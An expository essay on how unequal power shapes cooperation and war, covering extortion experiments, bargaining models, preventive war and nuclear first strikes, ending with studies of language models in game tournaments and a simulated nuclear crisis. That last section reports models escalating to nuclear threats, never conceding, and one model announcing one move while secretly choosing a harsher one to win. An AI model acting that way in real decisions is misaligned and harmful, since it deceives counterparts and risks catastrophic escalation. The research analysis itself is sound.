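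Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016), in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, gave one player more power than the others. In each group, a central player played the prisoner's dilemma separately with two partners for 60 rounds, with Axelrod's payoffs at ten cents a point. In 29 of the 46 groups, a third partner sat idle and earned nothing, and every ten rounds the central player could swap one of the active partners for the idle one.

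The central player's power to leave a partner without a game lowers that partner's minmax payoff from 10 cents a round to nothing. Without this power, a partner who retaliated could count on the payoff for mutual defection. With it, the folk theorem allows equilibria in which the central player defects almost all the time and both partners always cooperate.

| | No replacement | Replacement |
| --- | --- | --- |
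| **Groups** | 17 | 29 |
| **Central player's cooperation** | 39% | 45% |
| **Partners' cooperation** | 42% | 55% |
| **Central player's earnings per game, in cents** | 20.7 | 24.3 |
| **Partners' earnings per game, in cents** | 18.8 | 19.4 |
| **Central players who extorted** | 1 | 13 |

Hilbe and colleagues counted a central player as an extortioner if it cooperated at least 10% less often than its partners and the more cooperative partner still earned more than the other partner. The 13 extortioners earned 27.1 cents a game on average and the other 16 central players 22.1, while the extortioners' partners earned 16.1. A partner who cooperated less than the other active partner had a 61% chance of being replaced, compared with 21% for other partners. The extortioners cooperated in 44% of the first five rounds of each ten-round block and in 30% of the last five, when the next replacement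 decision was close.

Inequality therefore raised cooperation here, and nearly all of the extra money went to the player with the power. But the central players took much less than the theory allows. Even the extortioners earned slightly less on average than the 30 cents they would have made from steady mutual cooperation, and the most successful central player earned 34.3 cents out of a possible 50. More than half of the central players didn't extort at all, although most said afterwards that they knew they were in the stronger position. Some of them probably had a built-in limit, and others may have expected their partners to resist.

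### Unequal resources

Players can also be unequal because one has more to contribute. In a public goods game, each player receives an endowment every round and decides how much of it to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies each contribution by the contributor's productivity and divides the pot equally. In *Social dilemmas among unequals* (2019), Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues worked out when repetition can sustain full contributions from everyone.

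If two players have a productivity of 1.6, each unit contributed returns 0.8 to each of them, so the contributor loses 0.2 on it. When both have 50 units, a player who keeps its endowment saves 10 a round but loses 40 in every later round because the other stops contributing, so a δ of 0.25 is enough to deter it. When one has 75 and the other 25, the rich player saves 15 a round and later loses only 20, so δ must be at least 0.75. At 80 and 20, the rich player saves as much as it later loses each round, so no δ below 1 is enough.

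The result changes if one player is also more productive. Suppose the productivities are 1.9 and 1.3. The productive player gets back 0.95 of each unit it contributes, so it has little reason to keep its money even if it has a lot.

| Endowments (more productive player first) | 50 and 50 | 75 and 25 | 25 and 75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **δ needed for full contributions** | 0.37 | 0.23 | none |
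| **Joint earnings per round** | 160 | 175 | 145 |

Giving the more productive player the larger endowment makes full contributions easier to sustain and more valuable. They require the least patience (δ = 0.17) when that player gets about 69 of 100 units and the other gets the rest. If the more productive player has nearly everything, full contributions become impossible again, because the other player has too little to withhold.

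Hauser and colleagues tested this in an online experiment with two-player groups. Groups earned the most when the more productive player was also richer, and cooperation quickly broke down when the less productive player was richer. Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026), in *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, repeated the test with 550 students in Beijing. Players contributed about 70% of their money when the more productive one was richer, roughly the same as fully equal players, and about 55% when the less productive one was richer. That 55% is still a lot, given that threats can sustain only partial contributions in that game.

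Wang and colleagues also ran a version with another 554 students in which each player received a fixed reward only if contributions reached a threshold. Unequal endowments then lowered joint earnings whether or not the richer player was more productive. Suppose two equally productive players have 36 and 12 units and must contribute 24 between them to reach the threshold. If they contribute equal amounts, each gives 12, which is all the poorer player has. If they contribute equal shares of their endowments, they give 18 and 6. Players with equal endowments don't face this choice, because each would give 12 under either rule. The unequal groups often missed the threshold or overshot it in the early rounds.

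### Why the kind of power matters

These results can be reconciled because inequality can affect the two players differently. It can leave the strong player with little to lose from retaliation, as in the model of Colnaghi and colleagues. It can also give the weak player more to lose, as the right to replace partners did, and the weak player then cooperates more. Whether total cooperation rises depends on which effect is larger.

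Unequal power to punish mostly makes the weaker player more careful. Colnaghi and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by Bone and others in which it raised cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma where players could choose how much to invest. It did not raise cooperation in a similar experiment by Nikiforakis and others, where players could only cooperate or defect. In another experiment, by Kopelman, unequal punishing power promoted cooperation more when the powerful player used it to encourage joint cooperation than when they used it to exploit their partner.

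Compliance can also rise without mutual restraint. *Peer effects on compliance with extortive requests* describes an experiment in which one player could demand money from another in each round and punish a refusal. The number of rounds was limited, and standard theory predicted that the powerful player would never punish and the other would never pay. Instead, the powerful players punished more often and more severely as they gained experience, and most of the others paid.

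The strongest evidence that power helps cooperation comes from a computer simulation. In *Asymmetric Power Among Agents and the Generation and Maintenance of Cooperation*, Majeski put ten cooperative agents on a grid with fifty that always defected. Agents that did well multiplied, and those that ran out of resources died. Cooperators that never retaliated took over the population in 20% of runs across three games, including the prisoner's dilemma and chicken. That rose to 50% when they received higher payoffs than the defectors, and to 87% when they could instead refuse to deal with weaker agents that had defected on them.

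Majeski gave these advantages only to agents that would cooperate in any case, so the simulation shows the effects of power held by players with built-in restraint. In the experiment with replaceable partners, students received the power at random, and almost half of those who had it used it to extort their partners.

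## Unequal and shifting power between states

The students who extorted their partners could cut off a partner's income, but they could not take money the partner already had. A state with a strong enough army can seize a neighbour's territory or overthrow its government, and a player that no longer exists can't retaliate in the next round. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, compares such rivals to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer peace to a gunfight. Tit for Tat can't keep the peace between them, however long they expect to share a town, because the first defection kills its victim. States in this position need a reason to hold back that doesn't depend on later rounds, and Fearon finds one in the cost of war.

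### Why a deal usually beats a war

Suppose that A and B dispute a territory worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability *p*, and the war costs A *c*<sub>A</sub> and B *c*<sub>B</sub>. A can then expect *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> from war, so it prefers any larger share to fighting. B can expect 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub>, so it prefers any division that leaves A with less than *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. Every share for A between

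*p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>

is better for both than war. The range is as wide as the two costs added together, so it exists whenever fighting costs anything. The table uses costs of 0.1 for each side.

| A's chance of winning | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **A's expected gain from war** | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| **B's expected gain from war** | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| **Shares for A that both prefer to war** | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.8 to 1 |

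A fixed imbalance of power shifts the range of possible deals without shrinking it. In the repeated games of the previous section, enough inequality left no possible deal. Here even a very strong state gains something from a deal because it avoids the cost of a war, though the weak state may gain almost nothing. If A has a 0.9 chance of winning, it can demand nearly everything, and B is still slightly better off accepting than fighting.

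Fearon's result needs three assumptions. Leaders must not enjoy gambling on war, they must know that there is one true chance of victory even if they disagree about it, and they must be able to divide whatever they are disputing. The last assumption seems to fail in some cases. The dispute that led to the Franco-Prussian War of 1870 was about which prince would take the Spanish throne, which could hardly be divided. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, replies that the two sides could still have drawn lots, with the odds set to match their chances in a war, and avoided the losses of fighting. The obstacle is that the loser of the draw might fight anyway.

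Fearon concludes that rational states go to war for two main reasons. They may have private information and a motive to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal. Japan faced the first problem before its war with Russia in 1904. Many Russian officials had a low opinion of the Japanese army. Japan could not correct them just by announcing that its forces were good, and explaining how it planned to win might have spoiled the plan.

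Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, objects that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular dispute ends in war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. The objection is fair for a single crisis, but the theory can still predict which changes make war more likely. Its clearest prediction concerns rivals whose relative strength is changing.

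### When power is about to shift

A commitment problem arises when a deal that both sides prefer fails because one of them will later have reason to break it. Suppose that A and B now divide 1 unit of benefits in every round, with a δ of 0.9, and that the winner of a war takes everything from then on. Payoffs are averages per round, and war lowers each side's payoff by 0.1. B has a 0.7 chance of winning a war this round, but only a 0.3 chance from the next round on.

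B can expect 0.7 − 0.1, or 0.6, from attacking now. To prevent this, A can offer B everything in the current round. From the next round on, though, A could get 0.6 by fighting, so it would never settle for less, and B has no reason to believe a promise of more than 0.4. The current round counts for a tenth of the total and the later rounds for nine tenths. The best peace that B can count on is therefore worth

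0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46,

and B attacks. The war leaves A with only 0.2. Both would have been better off if A could have bound itself to leave B 0.65 in every round, since A would then have kept 0.35.

If B's chance of winning falls only to 0.5, A can credibly promise B 0.6 in later rounds. Peace is then worth up to 0.64 to B, so B doesn't attack.

| B's chance of winning after the shift | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
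| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Peace on the best terms A can credibly offer** | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| **Peace if A later takes all it can get** | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.55 |

The first row follows Powell's reasoning. In Fearon's version, the rising side makes all the demands and later pushes B down to what B would get from a war. The second row shows that B would then attack in all four cases, because war now is worth 0.6 to it. Whether a declining state is better off waiting therefore depends on both how far its strength will fall and how generous it expects its rival to be.

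The speed of the shift also matters. Suppose B's chance drops from 0.7 to 0.3 in four steps of 0.1, one per round. A can leave B everything until the fall is complete, which is worth 0.61 to B in total, so B keeps the peace. Powell uses this kind of calculation to derive a general rule that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one round than the two sides would save by not fighting.

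In Fearon's account, a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not because it fears a later attack. Even a rival that dislikes war will press for better terms once it can get them, so the declining state can have this fear without doubting the rival's intentions. Fearon applies this to 1914, when German leaders worried about the growth of the Russian army. Russia might have liked to promise that it would not push too hard in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced the promise, and a stronger Russia would have been drawn into pushing. He thinks this made German leaders more willing to risk war, but not that it caused the First World War by itself.

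In the model, a rising state also has a reason to stay weaker than it could be. If A can stop its rise while B still has a 0.46 chance of winning, A can just buy B off and end up with about 0.4, instead of the 0.2 it would get if B attacked. Fearon sees something similar in the old European practice of "compensation", by which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too.

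Concessions can themselves shift power, for example when the disputed land contains a mountain pass. Powell reports Fearon's result that such concessions needn't cause war, even if each leads to another, as long as each changes the military balance only a little. The stronger side then makes a series of demands, and the weaker side gives in to each. War breaks out only if a concession changes the odds abruptly. In Powell's version, if a war would destroy a fifth of what the sides are disputing, the probability of victory has to jump by about 0.25 to make war certain between patient rivals.

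### The American monopoly and preventive war

The United States was a declining power of this kind during its nuclear monopoly of 1945–49, since the Soviet Union was widely expected to build a bomb eventually. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in 1946 that a truly realistic country would destroy any unfriendly state's capacity to make atomic weapons. The government never adopted that policy.

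American leaders had several strategic reasons to hold back. The United States had about a dozen bombs in 1947 and about fifty in 1948. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon examined the plan for an atomic offensive against seventy Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill as many as 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30–40%, but would not make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing into Western Europe. In the model's terms, the American chance of a quick victory was lower than one would expect from its nuclear monopoly, and the cost of trying was high.

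The shift also came sooner than American intelligence expected. It had judged mid-1953 the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. A state that underestimates how fast it is losing its lead will miss the best time to attack without realizing it.

The American government had tried to remove the commitment problem by agreement. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, an international authority would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work, and the United States would have given up its bombs once the system was running. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and would not give up its veto over punishments for violations. Each government would have had to trust the other to behave well at a stage when the other had less reason to do so.

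Moral objections mattered too. President Truman said in a broadcast in September 1950 that preventive war was "the weapon of dictators". That month the Air Force suspended the head of its war college for telling a newspaper that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week. NSC-68, a secret policy paper from the same year, rejected a surprise attack because it probably wouldn't bring victory and because many Americans would find it repugnant. The paper was written for officials, so its moral argument was not simply for show. But there was also a practical argument against attacking, so we can't tell what effect the moral one would have had alone.

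President Eisenhower raised the question again after Truman's refusal. In a 1953 letter quoted by Powell, he worried about the cost of keeping up a deterrent forever. If that cost became unbearable, he wrote, the country might have to ask whether its duty to future generations required it to start a war at the best available moment. He seems to have believed that deterrence would work but doubted that the country could afford it. Powell treats the cost of deterrence as a separate cause of war. If a war would destroy 20% of two patient rivals' combined income, and arms cost them 25% of it in every year of peace, at least one of them would do better to fight. Around the end of 1954, Eisenhower's National Security Council formally rejected preventive war.

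### An attack on a weapons programme

A new nuclear arsenal is one of the few changes that can quickly shift the balance of power between two states. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* discusses work by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro on which power shifts are large and fast enough to create a serious danger of war. In their account, such shifts mostly come from a state's own decision to arm. A state that could be attacked for arming has little reason to try if its rival will certainly notice. Preventive wars therefore tend to happen when the rival is unsure whether the state is arming, and they sometimes target a programme that doesn't exist. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 on the suspicion that it was rebuilding its banned weapons, and afterwards found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.

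Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor is the best-known strike on a nuclear facility. France had built the reactor near Baghdad. Iraq said it was for research, but the Israeli government believed it would produce plutonium for bombs. On 7 June 1981, before the reactor had started operating, Israeli aircraft destroyed it, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French technician. The United Nations Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

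Iraq never rebuilt the reactor, and it had no bomb when it went to war over Kuwait ten years later. Supporters of the attack take this as proof of success. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, using Iraqi sources, argued in 2011 that the attack instead pushed Iraq toward the bomb. In her account, Iraq had been drifting toward a nuclear capability without a firm decision to build weapons. After the attack, Saddam Hussein ordered a secret programme to enrich uranium, which foreign inspectors did not discover until after the 1991 war. Nobody can say what Iraq would have done with a working reactor, but by Debs and Monteiro's reasoning the move into hiding harmed Israel, because it made Iraq's progress harder to judge.

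### Weapons that could disarm a nuclear rival

Even two equal states may be unable to keep a deal if an attack can destroy the enemy's ability to respond. Fearon shows that no settlement is self-enforcing once striking first, rather than second, raises a side's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war. If war costs each side 0.1 of the value of what is at stake, the limit is a 0.2 increase in the chance of winning. A second-strike capability protects the peace by keeping the advantage of striking first small and the cost of striking enormous.

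The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press think technology is weakening this protection. In 2006 they calculated that an American surprise attack would have a good chance of destroying all of Russia's long-range nuclear forces. In 2017 they argued more generally that accurate missiles and better sensors are making nuclear arsenals easier to destroy.

Improving a warhead's accuracy makes it more likely to destroy a missile silo than increasing its explosive power by the same factor. Suppose half the warheads of some type land close enough to a silo to destroy it. Halving the typical distance by which they miss raises that share to 94%, while doubling their explosive power raises it only to 67%.

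| Silos left out of 400 | One warhead per silo | Two warheads per silo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Original accuracy** | 200 | 100 |
| **Miss distance halved** | 25 | 1 or 2 |

Accurate weapons also need less explosive power. An attacker can therefore set off its warheads in the air and cause little fallout, which, as Lieber and Press point out, makes a disarming strike easier for a government to contemplate.

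Unlike silos, submarines and missiles on trucks move, so an attacker has to find all of them at roughly the same time. If a country has 40 mobile launchers and the attacker has a 95% chance of finding and destroying each, two survive on average, and the chance of destroying all of them is only 13%. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile Scud launchers for weeks without confirming that they had destroyed any. Missing a submarine could be worse, since a single American one can carry 20 missiles with several warheads each.

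Lieber and Press answer that sensors have improved greatly since 1991 and that the American navy tracked Soviet submarines successfully during much of the Cold War. Both points are true, but tracking some submarines some of the time is much easier than destroying every one at once, and a leader who ordered a disarming strike would risk losing whole cities if any survived. Part of Russia's weakness in 2006 came from neglect after the Soviet collapse, and it has since added new submarines and mobile missiles. The argument seems more worrying for states with small arsenals and few or noisy submarines, such as North Korea. China, which long kept a small force, began building some 300 new missile silos around 2020, and fear of a disarming strike is one plausible reason.

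Even if a state can't disarm its rival with a first strike, a larger nuclear arsenal might help it get its way. On the blog Duck of Minerva, the political scientist Matthew Kroenig defended the view that nuclear superiority gives a state an advantage in a crisis. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, whom he was arguing against, reject that view. The evidence is limited because there have been few nuclear crises, and the state with more nuclear weapons has often had other advantages. If Kroenig is right, governments have a reason to keep building weapons long after they have enough to destroy their rival.

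### When inequality keeps the peace

Some kinds of inequality reduce the fear of attack. In Schelling's model of surprise attack, the two sides' fears don't feed on each other. In *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (2010), the economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel model two sides that see the situation slightly differently, and neither can be sure how it looks to the other. Each side then has to worry that the other is worried about it, so their fears do build on each other.

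A one-round version shows what follows. Each side values peace at 10.

| | Each of two equal sides | Strong side | Weak side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **It alone attacks** | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| **Both attack** | 3 | 7 | −2 |
| **Only the other attacks** | −2 | 6 | −3 |
| **Chance of attack it can tolerate** | 37.5% | 67% | 90% |

An equal side that attacks gives up 3 points if the other would have stayed peaceful and saves 5 if the other attacks. It therefore prefers peace as long as it thinks the chance of an attack is below 3/8, or 37.5%. This threshold is its tolerance. When each side has private doubts about the other, peace is secure only if their tolerances add up to more than 100%. The equal sides' tolerances add up to 75%, so each may attack out of fear, although neither wants a war. The unequal sides' tolerances add up to 157%, because the strong side has little to fear from an attack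 and the weak side gains almost nothing by striking first.

Inequality helps here only because the strong side still prefers peace to conquest. If a successful attack were worth 11 to it instead of 8, it would attack a peaceful neighbour, and reassurance would not stop it. Chassang and Padró i Miquel distinguish fear from predation as motives for attack. Inequality can reduce fear while making predation more attractive. In their model, more weapons on both sides always make peace easier to sustain if both sides see the situation identically, but can make it harder over some range if they don't.

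### Goliath's Curse

Sechser (2010) points out in *Goliath's Curse* that states usually threaten considerably weaker opponents, yet these threats often fail. Of the 210 military threats in his dataset that demanded a change from the target between 1918 and 2001, well under half succeeded. If strength made threats more effective, we would expect weak states to give in to strong ones quickly.

Sechser explains this by reputation. A state that gives in may invite further demands, so it loses more by yielding than what it hands over. Suppose a strong neighbour demands a strip of land worth 5 to the target, and the target would lose 20 in a war. If the target thinks yielding creates an even chance of a later demand that would take 40 from it, its expected loss from giving in is 25, so it fights. The challenger could avoid the war by asking for less or by offering something worth more than 5 in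 return. He argues that military strength makes challengers more likely to underestimate the target's loss of reputation and so to offer too little.

Fearon's model gives another possible reason why strength makes a challenger careless. Suppose that A has a 0.8 chance of winning and makes B a final offer, knowing only that war would cost B between 0 and 0.4, with every value equally likely. A higher demand brings A more if B accepts but makes war more likely. A's best demand leads to war 25% of the time if war costs A 0.2, and 47.5% of the time if war costs A only 0.02. A state with low war costs also has less reason to find out how much its opponent would concede to avoid war.

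Sechser's main case is Finland. In October 1939 the Soviet Union asked Finland for some islands in the Gulf of Finland, a naval base and a strip of land near Leningrad, and offered about twice as much land further north in exchange. According to Fearon, the Finns refused largely because they couldn't trust Stalin not to use his new advantages to press for more. The Soviet Union attacked in November. Finland lost the war after three and a half months and gave up more land than Stalin had first demanded, but it remained independent. Small Wars Journal (2026) puts Finland's territorial losses in the conflicts of the period at roughly 10% and describes its Cold War neutrality as enforced.

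The fear of further demands was reasonable. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania accepted Soviet bases that same autumn, and the Soviet Union annexed all three in 1940. Still, Finland's case fits Sechser's theory imperfectly, because Stalin offered compensation and may have wanted the whole country anyway.

*Putin is discovering that overwhelming military power can be a curse* (2022), published by UVA's Batten School of public policy, compares Finland with Ukraine, which Russia invaded in 2022 after a similar campaign of threats had failed. In 1994 Ukraine had agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia had promised to respect its borders. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014.

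Records of threats may understate what strength can achieve. A weak state that expects to lose a dispute with a strong one will often concede before anyone makes a threat, so the cases that reach the threat stage are unusually hard. Sechser's figures therefore don't measure how much strong states get overall. Slantchev also argues that powerful states can use military threats to secure better peaceful outcomes and reduce the risk of war, but that their threats fail when overconfidence leads them to commit too little force.

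Slantchev (2004), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises and the Price of Peace*, notes that some countries may be too rich to show determination simply by spending money on larger forces. The $2 billion that the United States spent on strengthening its nuclear forces would have strained a poor country but was weak evidence of American intentions, although McNamara once claimed that nobody would believe the country had spent so much only to decide never to use them. Slantchev thinks mobilisation persuades mainly because it improves a state's chances in a war and so makes fighting more attractive to it.

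Resisting every demand to protect a reputation can also be a mistake. Treisman (2004) compares the declines of Britain and Habsburg Spain. Britain gave way selectively to some rivals, which seems to have slowed its decline, while Spain fought to show resolve whatever the losses and declined faster. The comparison suggests that giving in doesn't always bring the new demands that Sechser's targets fear, though the two empires declined a few centuries apart and differed in many other ways.

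### Can a strong state bind itself?

A threat must come with a believable promise to stop if the target complies, and a powerful state's promise is harder to believe. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that powerful states must therefore build a reputation for restraint if they want others to yield. They found support for this in a survey experiment that asked a representative sample of Americans to consider an imaginary dispute with China. The respondents were ordinary citizens with nothing at stake, so the experiment is weak evidence about how governments react.

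A reputation earned against rivals who could hit back is also a weak guarantee for one who soon can't. A firmer solution is to penalize breaking the promise. In the earlier example, A's promises failed because it could always get 0.6 by fighting after the shift. Suppose A joins a treaty whose breach would reduce its payoff by an extra 0.16 per round, through lost trade or allies. Fighting is then worth only 0.44 to A, so it can credibly leave B 0.56, and peace becomes worth just over 0.6 to B. The treaty can work even if A would still break it in some circumstances, as long as the penalty is large enough to close the gap between what B gets from attacking now and what it can expect from waiting.

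A country that has just won a major war has more power than it can expect to keep. It can use that power to take as much as possible at once, or it can accept limits on itself in exchange for an order that others support and that will outlast its advantage. The political scientist G. John Ikenberry calls the second course strategic restraint, and argues in *After Victory* (2001) that the United States took it after 1945. The United States tied itself to Western Europe through NATO and gave its partners a say in the new economic institutions. Ikenberry thinks democracies can commit to such limits more convincingly, because other governments can watch their decisions and lobby to change them.

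Two cases allow a rough comparison of how the superpowers treated allies that pulled away. In 1956 Hungary announced that it was leaving the Soviet alliance, and Soviet troops crushed its government within days. In 1966 France withdrew from NATO's military command and told American forces to leave, which they did by the following year. The comparison slightly overstates American restraint, because France remained in the alliance and its withdrawal did much less damage to American security than Hungary's would have done to Soviet control of Eastern Europe.

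American-led institutions did not stop the United States from acting alone when it cared enough. In 1971 President Nixon ended the dollar's convertibility into gold without consulting the allies whose currencies depended on it, and in 2003 the United States invaded Iraq without the Security Council's authorisation. The incentive Ikenberry describes for a leading state to bind itself is also strongest when that state expects its lead to shrink, because it will need the rules later. A state that expected to keep growing stronger would gain less from binding itself, except to avoid a preventive attack while it was rising.

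Limits on a state's arms or heavy industry can be more convincing than promises about how it will use its power. West Germany, whose recovery worried its neighbours, joined France and four other countries in 1951 in putting their coal and steel industries under a common authority. When Germany reunified in 1990, it accepted a treaty limit of 370,000 troops and repeated its promise not to make or own nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. A government can break such a treaty, but raising and equipping another hundred thousand soldiers takes years, and its neighbours would see the buildup while they were still strong enough to respond.

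## AI systems as players and as rivals

Researchers can give a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) the same contest twice, changing only the chance of another round or the rival's ability to hit back, and see whether it still shows restraint. Historians can't rerun a crisis this way, so they often can't tell whether a government held back out of calculation or because of some limit of its own. A model may, however, play a game differently from how it would act if the stakes were real.

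### Repeated prisoner's dilemmas

For *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments with Axelrod's payoffs. In six of them, two language models competed against ten fixed strategies, including Tit for Tat and permanent retaliation. Each of the twelve players began with two copies. Over five phases, strategies that scored above average gained copies and weak ones lost them. The chance that a match would end after each round differed between tournaments, and the models knew this chance. The table shows how often Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated.

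| Chance that the match ends after each round | 10% | 25% | 75% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Equivalent δ** | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 85% | 77% | 2% |
| **GPT-4o mini** | 88% | 87% | 96% |

When the chance of another round (δ) is 0.9 or 0.75, the threat of retaliation is enough to make cooperation the better choice against Tit for Tat. At 0.25, even permanent retaliation is too weak a threat. Gemini stopped cooperating when it was no longer to its advantage, as a calculating player would. GPT-4o mini cooperated whether or not it was to its advantage, which suggests a built-in limit. In the tournament with a 75% chance of ending after each round, it never defected first. In one match it mentioned the 75% in its written reasoning and still concluded that cooperating could build trust. This may reflect a poor grasp of the odds rather than goodwill, but a limit in a player's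 reasoning is built in too. GPT-4o mini had died out by the third phase, and Gemini ended with 16 of the 24 places.

The seventh tournament added Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and gave each match a 10% chance of ending after every round. Claude cooperated on the next move after 63% of betrayals, and Gemini after only 9%. All three models still cooperated in more than 90% of their moves, so this difference mattered little when matches were likely to be long. Claude finished with five of the 20 places, Gemini with six and GPT-4o mini with three.

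Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so luck may have affected which strategies survived. The contrast in the table is too large to be luck, but it comes from small, cheap models that their makers have since replaced several times.

### A simulated nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put three newer models in charge of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action didn't have to match the announcement.

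| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Games in which it reached limited nuclear use or higher** | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| **Games in which it reached a threat against cities or higher** | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| **Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war** | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| **Wins and losses without a deadline** | 6–0 | 1–3 | 0–4 |
| **Wins and losses with a deadline** | 2–4 | 3–5 | 6–2 |

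At least one side reached the level of limited nuclear use in 95% of games. This slightly overstates actual use because it also counts the two actions just below all-out war, which are threats to destroy cities. Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them in about 650 choices. The mildest action any model chose was returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9% of choices. The other side eased off in the next turn after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

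GPT-5.2's play changed the most when games had a deadline. Without one, it lost all four games against other models and reached the level of nuclear use in one of six appearances, counting both sides of its game against itself. With a deadline, it won 75% of its games and reached that level in all eight. In a crisis limited to 12 turns, Claude was close to outright victory on turn 11 and wrote that GPT-5.2's earlier restraint suggested its resolve might be cracking. GPT-5.2 then threatened to destroy Claude's cities and won.

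Payne suspects that the cause is OpenAI's training, in which people rate a model's answers and probably favour peaceful ones. On his account, this gave GPT-5.2 a strong leaning against escalation, though the prospect of certain defeat could outweigh it. Some of the leaning remained even then. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 twice ended up in one, but both times it had chosen a lesser action, which the simulation's random accidents escalated. These accidents resemble the slippery slope that Schelling described.

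### What the rules rewarded

Payne's scoring made restraint a losing move in most situations. The score was a single territorial balance. The side that chose the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to how much more aggressive it was, and a lead of 5 won outright. If neither side reached that lead, the side with more territory at the end won. One side's gain was always the other's loss, unless both launched all-out attacks in the same turn, which counted as mutual destruction.

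In the simulation, which had nuclear weapons but no guaranteed second strike, a state that launched alone gained territory. GPT-5.2 won both games in which an accident turned its choice into an all-out attack, because the game ended before Gemini could reply.

In Payne's tournament, a model that made a concession could only lose territory, because the rules offered nothing in return. The scenarios also warned against backing down. In one, allies would defect from a leader who looked weak, and in another, the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation". When GPT-5.2 played itself, neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, and the peace lasted all 40 turns. Most people would call this the best result in the tournament, but one copy ended with slightly less territory and so lost under the rules. Payne's finding that models never concede is therefore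 weak evidence about crises in which both sides would gain from a compromise.

The number of games is also small. If deadlines did not affect GPT-5.2's chances of winning, a split as lopsided as 0–4 without them and 6–2 with them would occur about 6% of the time. The change in its use of nuclear weapons, from one appearance in six to eight in eight, is much harder to explain by chance. But Payne attached deadlines only to certain scenarios, including the one about annihilation and one in which defeat meant the overthrow of the government. He acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. He does report that GPT-5.2 had held back in earlier runs of the annihilation scenario without an enforced deadline, which suggests that the deadline mattered.

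Even in the games without a deadline, the models knew that play would stop after 40 turns. A perfect optimizer would treat turn 40 like any other deadline and use backward induction. Claude did something like this in one game against GPT-5.2. It was losing on turn 40, so it announced that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward but instead threatened to destroy cities, and it won. In the game against itself, GPT-5.2 let turn 40 pass quietly. GPT-5.2's behaviour therefore seems to depend more on how strongly the scenario stresses the deadline than on whether there is a last turn.

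### Single decisions with no score to win

Models choose nuclear weapons much less often when they aren't told to win. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) uses 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations, 76 of them about escalation. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, advised a real state on a single decision. In the escalation scenarios, they could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. Depending on the model, they recommended one of the two nuclear options in 8% to 23% of their answers, mostly as a threat. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended actual nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it was also the model most likely to recommend not escalating.

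These rates count single answers, while Payne's count whole games with many choices. A player with a 1.9% chance of using nuclear weapons each turn would use them at least once in about 26% of 16-turn games, and Payne's games averaged roughly that length. So game length explains some of the gap, but the scoring and the scenarios probably explain more.

Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times and shuffled the order of the options. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on a third of them at most three agreed. Some of the variation depended on the details of the question. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when they advised North Korea. Three models chose them more often when the researchers added that the state's survival was at stake and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response. A researcher who runs each scenario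 only once or twice, as Payne did, can easily mistake one of several likely answers for a model's consistent behavior.

### A rival that cannot hit back

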